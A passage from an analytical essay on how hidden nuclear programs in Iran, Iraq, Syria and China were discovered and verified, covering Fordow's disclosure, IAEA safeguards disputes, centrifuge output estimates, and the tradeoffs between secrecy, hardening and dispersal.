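Inspections have provided a better test. In September 2018 Netanyahu identified a second warehouse, at Turquzabad in Tehran, which he said held equipment and material from the weapons program. Satellite images showed that Iran had removed a great deal from it after his April announcement. Israel may have prompted the removal by publicizing the archive. IAEA inspectors arrived in 2019 and still found particles of processed uranium. In 2020, after Iran had refused them access for months, they found more at two other undeclared locations, Varamin and Marivan.

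A fourth site, Lavisan-Shian in Tehran, had housed the weapons program's predecessor. Iran cleared it completely in late 2003 and early 2004, saying it was returning the land to the city. *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2025) describes the IAEA's findings about undeclared material and equipment at the four sites. In June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations.

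Together with the workshops and the Parchin samples, the particles make wholesale forgery of either the laptop files or the archive very unlikely. Israel could not easily have planted the particles at several sites under Iranian control, and Iran did not give the IAEA a credible explanation of how they got there. They do not authenticate every page of the archive, however, and they provide little evidence about weapon design.

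### How the sources compare

The Iraqi and Syrian cases add defectors and the al-Kibar photographs to the comparison.

| Source | Location or purpose | How late it came | What could distort it | How others checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defectors | Mainly purpose: an engineer explained Iraq's calutron plants | About nine years after laboratory work began | Hope of asylum or status; wanting to please the host | Inspectors found matching transformers and magnet parts; Curveball's claims had no comparable check |
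| Dissident groups | Mainly location: the NCRI placed Natanz correctly but mistook its function | Two years into construction, over a year before the pilot plant ran | The wish to bring down the government | Satellite images, then an IAEA visit |
| Recruited insiders | Either, depending on their access | Potentially early, while work is under way | Money, pressure, or a handler's expectations | Mostly in secret, against purchases and images |
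| Captured records | Mainly purpose, with names and places to visit | Laptop: about a year after the work; archive: over 14 years after the halt | Forgery, selective release, or staff exaggerating to superiors | Site visits, interviews and environmental samples |

The public record is thinnest for recruited insiders, because governments protect them. Lewis thinks Urs Tinner, a member of Khan's network, is the best explanation for what Washington knew about Iran. According to a book by the journalist Ron Suskind, American intelligence recruited Tinner in the 1990s and left him in place to identify Khan's customers. Someone in that position can report a purchase years before there is a building to photograph, but may never learn where the equipment ends up.

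A source's motives are a poor guide to whether a particular claim is true. The NCRI had an obvious political aim, and NCRI-US's *NCRI to Reveal New Information on Iran Regime’s Terror Network* (2025) still describes it as a parliament-in-exile working for a new, non-nuclear republic. But its claim about Natanz was easy to test, because anyone with a satellite image could look for a construction site. Satellite images could not have distinguished Hussein Kamel's true statements about Iraq from his false one.

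One advantage of records is that their writers were usually addressing colleagues, not trying to persuade a foreign government. Records can also arrive in time for a strike. The al-Kibar photographs, which journalists say came from an official's computer, reached Washington months before the reactor could start. In Iran, the evidence arrived in an order less useful to an attacker. In 2002 the United States had the coordinates of Natanz and Arak but not the plan for five weapons. By the time the laptop arrived, Iran had halted most of the work it described.

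## Iran, 2002–2012: the enrichment plant at Fordow

Iran kept some sites of the Amad Plan, its alleged bomb project, after it halted most of the work in late 2003. One was a set of tunnels under a mountain about 20 kilometers north of Qom, on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an elite branch of Iran's armed forces. Iran named the enrichment plant there Fordow, in honor of a village that had lost many people in the war with Iraq. It told the IAEA about the plant in September 2009, and the United States bombed it in June 2025.

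Inspectors first visited in October 2009. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009), they found a plant at an advanced stage of construction, designed for 16 cascades with about 3,000 centrifuges in total. Workers had installed the mounting pads, pipes and cables but no centrifuges. Iran said the plant would enrich uranium to no more than 5 percent.

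### What 3,000 centrifuges could produce

Iran planned to install the IR-1, its first-generation centrifuge. FAS's *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* estimates that each IR-1 performed about 0.5 separative work units a year, so 3,000 of them would perform about 1,500 a year.

One year's fuel for a large power reactor takes over 100,000 units, so at that rate Fordow would have needed more than 65 years to make it. Even if its IR-1 machines had reached their theoretical maximum of 3 units each, the plant would have needed about 11 years.

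A bomb takes far less work. FAS assumed 27.8 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium, which contains one significant quantity. The time then depends on the starting material:

- From natural uranium, the job takes about 6,400 units, or more than four years.
- From uranium that Natanz had already enriched to 3.5 percent, it takes about 1,330 units, or a little under 11 months.

The second route would have used roughly 1,500 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. Natanz had produced 1,763 kilograms by the end of October 2009, all of it under IAEA safeguards.

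Analysts disagreed about the IR-1's output. In *Nuclear Engineering International*, Ivanka Barzashka and Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists calculated only 0.44 units a year. Albright and Brannan (2009) argued in *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article on the Fordow Enrichment* that even 0.6 to 0.7 was too low, because some of the machines the IAEA counted at Natanz were probably broken or idle. They expected 1.0 to 1.5 from new machines at Fordow. They also assumed a bomb needs only 15 to 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, before losses in manufacture.

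| Estimate | Units per machine per year | Starting material | Weapons-grade uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAS | 0.5 | Natural uranium | 27.8 kg in over four years |
| FAS | 0.5 | 3.5 percent enriched | 27.8 kg in just under a year |
| Nuclear Engineering International | 0.44 | Natural uranium | One significant quantity in 3.4 years |
| Albright and Brannan, low case | 0.6–0.7 | Natural uranium | 12–14 kg a year |
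| Albright and Brannan, expected case | 1.0–1.5 | Natural uranium | 20–30 kg a year |

The third estimate is shorter than the first, despite the weaker machines, because it assumes that Iran would leave more uranium-235 in the waste. That uses more uranium but takes less enrichment work.

The evidence better supports the lower output figure for Natanz as it was running in 2009. Barzashka and Oelrich (2009) point out in *Response to Critiques Against Fordow Analysis* that their critics relied on Iranian logbooks. Over nearly a year, Iran recorded 924 kilograms of enriched product, while the IAEA's calibrated measurements showed 814. The higher output figures would fit only if at least half of the machines had been idle. This doesn't settle how well Fordow would have run, and Albright and Brannan had reason to expect some improvement over Natanz.

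American officials said the Fordow plant was the right size for "a bomb or two a year". In the U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, the intelligence agencies estimated about one bomb a year and said Iran could also use the plant for centrifuge research. They still judged that Iran had stopped its weapons program in 2003.

### Four accounts of when construction began

| Account | Date | Basis |
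|---|---|---|
| Iran | Second half of 2007 | Letter to the IAEA, October 2009 |
| United States | 2006 | Unpublished intelligence |
| IAEA | Work between 2002 and 2004, resumed in 2006 | Commercial satellite images |
| Iranian archive | Planned start in September 2001; building under way by 2004 | Schedule, tunnel plans and a photograph |

The first three accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Iran could have dug the tunnel before deciding to put centrifuges in it. Iran said the site was one of several protected centers the military had already prepared, and that its civilian Atomic Energy Organization took it over in 2007. Iranian officials also told inspectors that they had changed the number of centrifuges in each cascade to fit the space, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*. They presented this as evidence that the tunnel wasn't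 designed for enrichment. Some outside experts found the general idea plausible in 2009. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran May Have Been Re-Purposed* suggested that Iran had converted an ordinary military tunnel some time after March 2005.

The institute changed its mind because of the archive that Israel stole in 2018. Albright and colleagues matched tunnel plans and a photograph of support buildings from the archive to satellite images of Fordow. The Amad Plan's managers called the site Al Ghadir and expected to finish the plant by March 2004. A progress table from the first half of 2002 shows that work had not yet started. One early layout fits about 3,000 centrifuges into the tunnels, close to the number Iran declared seven years later.

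If the documents are genuine, Iran planned an enrichment plant at the site years before 2007. The archive has nothing on the site after 2003, so it does not rule out that the Atomic Energy Organization received the tunnels in 2007. Iran's statement could therefore be accurate about the handover but misleading about the site's earlier history.

The satellite record also shows a lull in tunneling in 2004 and 2005, roughly when Iran had voluntarily suspended its enrichment work. Iran extended the suspension to all such work in November 2004 and announced in January 2006 that it would resume research and development, according to the IAEA (2010).

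### The search for a second plant

After Natanz was exposed in 2002, Western intelligence agencies expected Iran to build another enrichment plant in secret. The reason, an American official said in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), was that inspectors would notice if Iran made weapons-grade uranium at Natanz, and if Iran expelled them, everyone would assume it was pursuing a weapon.

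The CIA noticed the mountain near Qom in 2006, when Iran moved an anti-aircraft battery there, according to TIME's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure*. The battery showed only that something at the site was valuable. Syria had avoided giving that clue at al-Kibar by leaving its reactor undefended. Satellite images of Qom revealed extensive digging, and it remained one of several suspect sites under observation, Western officials said in Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site*.

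Some analysts suspected a decoy to draw attention away from the real plant. The journalist Gareth Porter, in Global Issues' *Iran Uses Fear of Covert Nuclear Sites to Deter Attack* (2010), argues that Iran knew satellites were watching and placed the battery there to be seen. A simpler explanation is that Iran wanted to defend the site. According to the American talking points, *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*, only the most senior officials of the Atomic Energy Organization knew the plant existed, which would be odd if Iran had wanted it noticed.

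Identifying the plant took about three years and several kinds of evidence. American, British and French agencies did much of the work together, and Israel also took part. Albright and colleagues report that in late 2007 one government saw work in satellite images that made it more suspicious, and that another then added information, probably from a human source. Roland Jacquard, a French security consultant, told TIME that the Americans also used material from hacked Iranian computers. In early 2009 the agencies learned that Iran was installing the infrastructure for centrifuges, and they became highly confident that it was building an enrichment plant.

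At the White House briefing, an official said the United States had information "from the very beginning" that Iran intended the site for centrifuges. That claim is hard to reconcile with the debate about a decoy. Perhaps there were early reports that few analysts trusted. The official also said that revealing the site too early would have been a terrible mistake, because a half-dug tunnel could have many uses.

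### The letter of 21 September 2009

In the summer of 2009 the three governments began preparing a joint presentation for the IAEA, which the White House wanted ready by the third week of September. Iran had agreed to hold talks with them and three other powers on 1 October. A Western diplomat quoted by Deccan Herald said that if the three governments had exposed the plant first, others would have accused them of wrecking the talks.

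On Monday, 21 September, Iran wrote to the IAEA that it had "decided to construct a new pilot fuel enrichment plant" and would provide details later. The three intelligence agencies briefed the IAEA in Vienna on Thursday. On Friday, 25 September, President Barack Obama, President Nicolas Sarkozy of France and Prime Minister Gordon Brown of Britain announced the plant at a summit in Pittsburgh.

American officials said Iran had written because it had learned that its secret was out, but they would not say how Iran had found out. Global Issues' *U.S. Story on Iran Nuke Facility Doesn't Add Up* (2009) notes that an official first said the United States had "learned" this and later said only "we believe". But when a reporter asked whether the United States had learned this before Monday, the official said yes. The intelligence agencies were more cautious, writing "We do not know" in their part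 of the government's prepared answers when addressing why Iran had revealed the plant.

Iran maintained that it had acted early and legally. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad called the plant "perfectly legal", relying on the original rule, which required 180 days' notice.

That rule cannot explain why Iran wrote when it did. Iran told the IAEA that the plant would open in 2011, so by its own reading of the rule it did not have to report anything before July 2010. American officials thought enrichment might begin in 2010, which would have made the deadline earlier, but inspectors saw unconnected pipes at the plant in October 2009, so a start in early 2010 was unlikely.

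Iran also did not claim that the rule had obliged it to write. According to the IAEA, Iran cited a desire to cooperate. It gave the same reason the next day, when it sent design information for a planned power reactor at Darkhovin that inspectors had requested in December 2007. Iran may therefore have wanted to improve its record before the October talks. This is compatible with the American explanation, since a government that suspects it is about to be exposed has a strong reason to look cooperative. Fear of exposure is the best available explanation for the timing, and the 180-day rule allowed Iran to disclose the plant without admitting a violation.

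### Which reporting rule applied

Since February 2003 Iran had been under the stricter rule, which applies from the decision to build. In March 2007 it announced a return to the 180-day rule. Arms Control Wonk's *Modified Limited Hangout @ Qom, MNSR* (2009) observes that a construction date in the second half of 2007 therefore suited Iran's legal case. If Iran had decided to build the plant in 2006, it broke the stricter rule even if that rule stopped applying in March 2007, as Iran claimed.

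Iran argued that the stricter rule had never bound it because its parliament had not ratified the change. Acton (2009), in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility*, replies that parliament had not ratified the original version either. Both versions belong to the Subsidiary Arrangements, technical documents that fill in the details of a state's safeguards agreement. Iran's agreement requires both sides to consent to any change in them, and the IAEA had not consented to a return to the original rule. The IAEA concluded that Iran should have reported Fordow much earlier, even if it decided to build the plant in late 2007.

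It is less clear how serious the breach was. Months before the plant became public, the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) found Iran's return to the old 180-day rule inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements. But the safeguards agreement itself requires only that a state provide design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives, and the IAEA had accepted the 180-day rule as meeting this requirement for some 22 years. The statement therefore concluded that it was difficult to call the change a breach of the agreement itself.

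The legal scholar Dan Joyner went further and argued that the Subsidiary Arrangements might not be binding at all. Persbo (2010) disagrees in *Acton vs Joyner*, arguing that the main agreement would make little sense without them. The IAEA has the stronger case on Iran's duty to report. Its lawyers' caution still matters, because a late report is a weaker justification for punishing a state than proof that it diverted nuclear material.

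### Threats of attack as a reason to dig

In its October letter, Iran said that growing threats of military attack had led it to prepare "contingency centers" for various organizations. Natanz was among the threatened targets, so the Atomic Energy Organization asked for one of these centers to continue enriching if someone bombed Natanz. Ali Akbar Salehi, who headed the organization, said Fordow had passive protection from the rock and active protection from the missiles at the nearby base.

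Iran's fear of an attack was reasonable. Barzashka and Oelrich note in *Waiting for Answers on Fordo* that Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and that there were persistent hints it might attack Iran. The archive supports this part of Iran's explanation. The tunnel plans from before 2004 include traps to absorb the blast from bombs at the entrances, so Iran evidently expected an air attack from the start. But according to the same archive, the plant was for weapons-grade uranium, which undermines the rest of Iran's explanation.

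FAS's *The Revelation of Fordow+10* questions whether such a small plant could serve as a backup. Natanz had about 8,700 centrifuges by November 2009, and Iran had designed it for some 54,000. Fordow could have kept enrichment going after an attack, as Iran said in its letter, but only on a much smaller scale.

An Iranian website offered a different rationale, that a protected plant would deter an attack on Natanz by making it pointless. Barzashka and Oelrich argue that other governments threatened Natanz because it could make bomb material, so a backup would deter them only if it could do the same. Even a government with purely civilian aims might therefore build a backup sized for weapons. This makes Fordow's size weaker evidence that Iran had decided to build a bomb, though the archive provides more direct evidence of that intent before 2004.

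### One plant or a hidden network

Barzashka and Oelrich thought Fordow was too small for either reactor fuel or a weapons program. Starting with natural uranium, it would take 3.4 years to produce the first batch of material for a bomb, too long for a state racing to build one. This route would also require another secret plant to convert the uranium into gas, because the one at Esfahan was under safeguards. Starting with enriched uranium from Natanz would cut the time to about a year, but inspectors would almost certainly notice the missing uranium long before then. They concluded that Fordow made sense only with much better centrifuges or as one of several similar plants, the others perhaps undiscovered.

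In October, Iran assured the IAEA that it had no other undeclared nuclear facilities under construction or in operation. Writing for the Federation of American Scientists, Oelrich took this assurance seriously, because Iran could hardly give an innocent explanation if another plant turned up later. Barzashka was more skeptical, since Iran might be relying on its own definition of what it had to declare. In November, Iran announced plans for ten more enrichment plants. The two analysts took this as support for their argument, although plans for future plants are poor evidence that hidden ones already existed.

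Albright and Brannan objected that Iran would expect to be caught in any dash for a bomb, so it would want a plant that attackers did not know about or could not easily destroy, even a slow one. Barzashka and Oelrich replied that speed would matter more, so Iran would do better to expel the inspectors and use the larger plant at Natanz. Which choice would be better for Iran depends largely on how soon Natanz would be attacked. If an attack came within weeks, the extra centrifuges there would be of little use.

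The archive suggests another explanation for Fordow's size. Under a draft agreement that Israeli officials date to about 2001, the Atomic Energy Organization would supply uranium enriched to 3 percent, and the Defense Ministry would enrich it to over 90 percent. Starting with 3 percent material instead of natural uranium would let the plant produce about three times as much weapons-grade uranium, roughly 30 kilograms a year by the Israeli officials' estimate. On this evidence, Iran designed Fordow as the second half of a production chain, so the plant depended more on a supply of 3 percent uranium than on other plants like it.

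This does not rule out other hidden sites. The Amad Plan also included a pilot centrifuge plant whose location remains unknown. It is unclear where Fordow would have obtained its enriched uranium in 2009, because the output of Natanz was under safeguards. Albright and colleagues suggest an undeclared purchase abroad or a plan to seize the Natanz stock in a crisis.

### The second hall and four declared purposes

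The plant's purpose in 2009 is harder to establish than its original purpose. Albright and colleagues describe inspectors' observations from that October, which the IAEA did not publish at the time. In one of the two centrifuge halls, the pipes were suited to making low-enriched uranium, as Iran had declared. In the other, workers were tearing out the pipes and cutting into the rock to enlarge the area where uranium enters the cascades. Iran said it had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger equipment.

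Several inspectors suspected that Iran was removing evidence. A hall that received uranium already enriched to 20 percent would use only small feed containers, because large ones could set off an accidental chain reaction, so it would need less room than a hall that received natural uranium. But another government later obtained a drawing, apparently from 2007, that showed cascades for low-enriched uranium at Fordow. Albright and colleagues think the drawing may have been part of a cover story or an alternative design. The inspectors' observations fit a weapons purpose well, but they are indirect evidence, and Iran has always denied that the plant was meant for weapons.

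Iran then changed the plant's declared purpose three times in less than three years. In October 2009 it said all 16 cascades would enrich uranium to 5 percent. In September 2010 it assigned half the plant to research on advanced centrifuges, and in June 2011 it said it would enrich to 20 percent. Fordow began producing 20 percent uranium in December 2011, according to NTI's *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant*. By early 2012 Iran had settled on producing both 3.5 and 20 percent uranium. Inspectors now had regular access, but the plant remained under the mountain.

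## Secrecy, hardening and dispersal compared

Fordow relied on secrecy, hardening and dispersal at once. It was secret until 2009, it lay under a mountain, and Iran called it a backup for Natanz. States find the three protections hard to combine because each tends to undermine the others.

### How the protections conflict

Secrecy slows a program. Iraq had to buy equipment through several channels, and teams that know little about each other's work are slow to notice each other's mistakes. Vipin Narang, a political scientist who studies how states pursue the bomb, says in IndraStra's *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats* (2017) that hiding a program forces "inefficiencies into the process". The delay also gives other governments more time to find the program.

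Hardening, unlike secrecy, still protects a site after a rival has found it. But tunnels take years to dig, satellites can photograph the excavation, and air defenses suggest that something valuable is nearby. An anti-aircraft battery first drew the CIA's attention to the mountain near Qom. Syria avoided drawing such attention to al-Kibar by leaving it undefended, so the reactor had no protection once Israel identified it.

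Dispersal gives the attacker more targets to find and hit. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Iraq and Syria each had one main facility when Israel attacked, whereas an attacker would probably have had to destroy six in Iran to set its program back significantly. But every extra site needs builders, guards and suppliers who might talk, and all the sites must share the same few experts. Iraq's duplicate of the Tarmiya plant took three years of construction work and never enriched any uranium.

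### China's underground plutonium plant

In the 1960s China had reason to fear attack by either superpower. President John F. Kennedy seriously considered using force to stop China from getting the bomb, and Fuhrmann lists tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs among the American options. The Soviet Union considered a strike during a border crisis in 1969, when China already had nuclear weapons.

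China responded with the Third Front, a campaign that began in 1964 to build military and heavy industry deep in the interior. The government required the campaign's nuclear plants to combine secrecy, hardening and dispersal. According to Zhang's *The History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in China*, they had to be "near mountains, scattered and concealed (later in caves)".

In 1966 China began building Plant 816 inside a mountain near Fuling, now part of Chongqing. It was to be the country's second base for making plutonium, with a reactor and a reprocessing plant. The Central Military Commission canceled the project in 1984, after China had spent about 740 million yuan and finished roughly 85 percent of the plant, which never produced any plutonium. The site stayed secret until 2002, according to China Bound's *816 Project* (2026).

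*China's Historical Plutonium Production* attributes the cancellation to the delays of building underground, but that is probably only part of the explanation. By the early 1980s China's foreign relations had improved, and it had decided to make less plutonium and highly enriched uranium as part of its economic reforms. But the digging explains why the plant was still unfinished after 18 years, by which time China no longer needed it.

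China could tolerate the delay because it had other reactors. The first had started in 1966. Zhang reports in *China's HEU and Plutonium Production and Stocks* that a second, near Guangyuan in Sichuan, started in 1973. A state whose only reactor was the one inside the mountain would have had no plutonium.

### A simple model of survival

A simple model helps compare the protections. A program succeeds if enough of it survives one round of attacks. The probabilities are illustrative and do not describe any real program.

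Suppose first that a state has one secret site with no hardening. The attacker finds it with probability 0.3 and, once it is found, destroys it with probability 0.95. The site is therefore lost with probability 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 and survives with probability 0.715. A known, hardened site that an attack destroys with probability 0.5 survives only half the time.

Now suppose the state builds four unhardened sites and needs any two of them. More sites leave more traces, so the attacker finds each one with probability 0.4, independently of the others. The state loses each site with probability 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38, and the program fails only if it loses three or four:

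4 × 0.62 × 0.38³ + 0.38⁴ ≈ 0.16

With dispersal, the program therefore succeeds with probability 0.84, the best result so far. But it is unlikely to stay secret, because the chance that the attacker finds at least one site is 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.87.

The advantage also depends on the sites being discovered independently. Suppose instead that one insider knows about all four sites and exposes them with probability 0.4, and that otherwise they all stay hidden. Each site is as likely to be found as before. But if the insider talks, two or more sites survive the bombing only 1.4 percent of the time, so the probability of success falls to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.014 ≈ 0.61. On these assumptions, four sites are better than one secret site only if the probability that the insider exposes them is below about 0.29.

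The table adds some variations.

| Program | Assumptions | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One secret, unhardened site | Found with probability 0.3 | 0.715 |
| The same site, taking twice as long to build | Found with probability 0.51 | 0.52 |
| One known, hardened site | Destroyed with probability 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Four unhardened sites, two needed | Each found independently with probability 0.4 | 0.84 |
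| The same four, three needed | As above | 0.51 |
| The same four, all needed | As above | 0.15 |
| Four unhardened sites, two needed | One insider exposes all with probability 0.4 | 0.61 |

The second row shows the effect of the delays that secrecy causes. If construction takes twice as long and the risk of discovery accumulates at the same rate, the chance of discovery rises from 0.3 to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, which removes most of the advantage over a known hardened site.

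The rows for three and four necessary sites show why duplicating work differs from dividing it among sites. A backup enrichment plant makes a program more robust. But if a state puts conversion, enrichment and metalworking in separate places with no duplicates, the attacker needs to find only one of them.

A state could also bury its one secret site rather than use an ordinary building. If burial cuts the chance of destruction from 0.95 to 0.5, it helps only as long as the digging does not raise the chance of discovery above 0.57.

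The model assumes that the attacker strikes whatever it finds, but President George W. Bush refused to bomb al-Kibar even though his intelligence agencies were highly confident it was a reactor. An attacker that finds one of four sites may watch it in the hope of finding the others, or may strike again later. The model also leaves out the possibility that the state rebuilds, or moves its fissile material before the bombers arrive. Exposure can bring sanctions and inspections without any bombing, so the 0.87 chance of losing secrecy is worse for the state than the model implies. Neither side knows the real probabilities, so a government may rely on secrecy it has already lost.

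### Which states choose to hide

Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, asks how states pursue nuclear weapons, where most earlier research had asked why. He classifies all the known pursuers by strategy and examines India's long path to the bomb in detail. He distinguishes four strategies:

- *Hedging* means developing the ability to build a bomb without deciding to build one.
- *Sprinting* is an open rush to the bomb.
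- *Sheltered pursuit* relies on a major power that tolerates the program for its own reasons.
- *Hiding* means trying to finish a weapon before anyone can stop it.

Narang's later book divides hedging into three types. Shaw (2022) summarizes its reasoning in a review, *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*. A state will hedge if it faces no acute threat, has a formal guarantee from a great power, or lacks domestic agreement on wanting a bomb. Otherwise, it will actively pursue a weapon, and its method depends on whether others could stop it militarily or economically. The United States and Russia were strong enough to sprint. Pakistan was vulnerable, but the United States needed its help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and sheltered its program. A vulnerable state without such a patron has to hide and, in Narang's words, expects "a violent fate if discovered".

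Most of the remaining candidates are vulnerable, so Narang expects hiding to be common. Iraq after 1981 and Syria fit the theory well. Iran fits less well. MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* quotes Narang listing it among the hedgers, yet Iran built both Natanz and Fordow in secret. A state can evidently hide its plants while keeping its decision about a weapon open, so a hidden plant alone does not reveal which strategy the state is following.

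Narang points out that Iraq and Libya tried to build nuclear weapons in secret and failed, while North Korea succeeded. Shaw objects that Narang studied only states that had seriously considered nuclear weapons, so his theory cannot explain why most states never did. A list of states that hid nuclear programs can include only those whose programs were discovered or later admitted. If a government hid a program and quietly gave it up, the list would omit that case, making hiding look more likely to end in exposure than it is.

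### How cheap a hidden plant can be

Kemp's history of centrifuge programs bears on how many resources dispersal requires. For the history, he and his colleagues interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. He concluded that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports.

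In a passage reproduced in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), Kemp writes that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able to make material for one bomb a year, perhaps for as little as $20 million in 2014. At that price, four plants would cost about $80 million, less than the $110 million Iraq agreed to pay its Yugoslav contractor for Tarmiya alone. If Kemp is right, centrifuges make dispersal much cheaper and, because the plants would employ far fewer people, reduce the risk that an insider will talk.

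But the uranium gas for the centrifuges has to come from a conversion plant. Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols Produced by UF6 Released*, proposes searching for the particles that conversion plants emit, because these may be easier to detect than the centrifuges. His emission estimates are rough and rest on limited data. Even so, if one conversion plant supplies all four enrichment plants, the whole program depends on that plant and is much less dispersed than it appears.

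The historical programs also may not show how fast a state can work while hiding from bombers, because some of the countries, such as Italy and Sweden, had little reason to fear an air strike. Kemp thinks the main remaining obstacle is running a research and development program, and says Libya, and possibly Iraq, lacked the ability to do so. Secrecy makes management harder, so cheap centrifuges probably do more to help well-run states hide than badly run ones.

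### Whether bombs can reach a hardened plant

In *Osirak Redux?*, Raas and Long (2007) argue that Israel could attack Iran's nuclear sites with at least as much confidence as it had before the Osirak raid. Their earlier working paper (Raas and Long 2006) sets out the calculations. They selected three sites whose loss would most delay an Iranian bomb: the conversion plant at Esfahan, the enrichment plant at Natanz and the heavy-water complex at Arak.

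Natanz was the hardest target, with two large halls 8 to 23 meters underground. Raas and Long assumed Israel would drop heavy guided bombs in pairs, the second following the first into its crater. They gave each pair a 50 percent chance of getting through. Twelve pairs would put an average of six bombs inside, three in each hall. They thought this would probably ruin most or all of the centrifuges. The whole operation would take about 50 strike aircraft.

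The 50 percent figure depends heavily on assumptions about accuracy, crater size and reliability. When Raas and Long vary these in an appendix, the result ranges from 12 to 70 percent. At 12 percent, the twelve pairs would put only one or two bombs inside. At 50 percent, the chance of getting at least three into each hall is about 43 percent. Fewer might have been enough, since centrifuges are delicate and the bombs that exploded above the halls could have brought down the roof.

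But Israel would also have had to destroy more than 98 percent of the centrifuges in a full plant at Natanz. Iran planned to install more than 50,000 there, and Raas and Long note that it could enrich uranium, though slowly, with fewer than 1,000, so hardening can succeed even if most of the machines are lost.

Raas and Long conclude that precision weapons can reliably destroy deeply buried targets, and that the main obstacle to such attacks is finding the sites. If so, secrecy protects a program better than hardening does. Their target list covers only known sites, and they acknowledge that Iran might have another conversion plant they do not know about.

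The conclusion also depends on how deep a state can dig. In 2011, two years after Iran disclosed its mountain plant at Fordow, Long returned to the question in RealClearWorld's *Would an Israeli Strike on Iran Work?* and listed the plant first among the changes. In the original version, Tablet's *Can They?*, he still thought an Israeli strike was likely to succeed, but considered it harder than before.

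### When states attack and whether it works

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, statistically analyzed every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so, looking for what those cases had in common. States were more likely to act against a program when they thought its owner might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. A history of violent conflict between the two states was an important sign of this. Fuhrmann and Kreps found no support for the common view that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers.

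The size of the effect is uncertain. In Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistical model, the coefficient for violent conflict is 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8. Fox and colleagues reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same figures. This rules out a calculation error but does not test whether the cases were classified correctly.

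The finding about condemnation fits some individual cases poorly. Fuhrmann reports that India decided against bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s partly because officials expected the world to condemn them. Bush gave a similar reason for not bombing al-Kibar. This may be partly because the data include states that only considered an attack. A government that plans a strike and then drops it for fear of the consequences still counts as a case of targeting, so the data may understate how much that fear deters strikes.

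In 2011 the same two scholars examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 to find out whether such attacks delay a bomb. The peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks were less effective, often because the operation failed or the attacker did not know where the important targets were. The attacks that worked came well before the target country was close to a bomb, which is when attacks are hardest to justify under international law.

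These results rest on very few peacetime cases. Good Authority, a political science website, counted only two, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria, before the 2025 attacks on Iran. Even if both had been clear successes and a random sample, the true success rate could be as low as 22 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Neither was an entirely clear success, since historians still dispute how much time the Osirak raid gained, and civil war may explain why Syria never tried again.

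Adding more cases creates other problems. Fuhrmann also lists American missile strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998, when there was no full-scale war. He writes that the 1993 strike significantly curtailed Iraq's electromagnetic separation program, but the Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear program in 1991. If so, there was little left to curtail. In such a small sample, classifying one or two cases like this differently could change the result.

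The cases are also a biased sample. Attackers choose targets they expect to destroy, and the two Israeli raids each hit a single unhardened reactor that had not started up, so their success is weak evidence about how a strike on several buried plants would fare. But states also tend to attack the rivals they consider most dangerous, and these may be the most determined to rebuild. That would make attacks look less effective than they would be against an average program.

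Secrecy also biases the data. Nobody can attack, or consider attacking, a program they have not found, so the data include only cases in which secrecy had at least partly failed and cannot show how often it succeeds.

States may also have learned from earlier attacks. Ford found that the Osirak raid led others to harden or duplicate their facilities, and expected the next strike to cause a shorter delay as a result. Reiter, quoted by the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, wrote that states seeking nuclear weapons now routinely disperse and conceal their programs. Iran followed this pattern, but twenty years after the Osirak raid, Syria began building its al-Kibar reactor above ground in an unhardened building.

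## Why threatened states reveal what they had hidden

A state that keeps a weapons program completely secret cannot use it to frighten an enemy. Some governments have therefore chosen to disclose what they had hidden, a step known as unveiling, even though it may give an attacker a target. They do it for at least four reasons:

- *To deter*: to persuade an enemy that an attack would be too dangerous or achieve too little.
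- *To bargain*: to raise the price that other governments must pay for restraint.
- *To surrender a program*: to give it up in return for security or an end to sanctions.
- *To forestall exposure*: to announce a site before a rival does, as Iran probably did with Fordow in September 2009.

A government may have several of these aims at once and seldom admits to them. The best evidence of its aims is usually whom it told, when, and what it withheld.

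### When disclosure pays

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates the problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*. In the film, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if the United States launches a nuclear attack. But it has not announced the machine, so the machine deters nobody.

That machine would have worked just as well if everyone had known about it. Green and Long focus more on what they call clandestine capabilities, which may become useless once the enemy learns of them. A state that can exploit a flaw in an enemy's missiles, for example, cannot prove this without helping the enemy fix the flaw, and the enemy may not believe the claim without proof.

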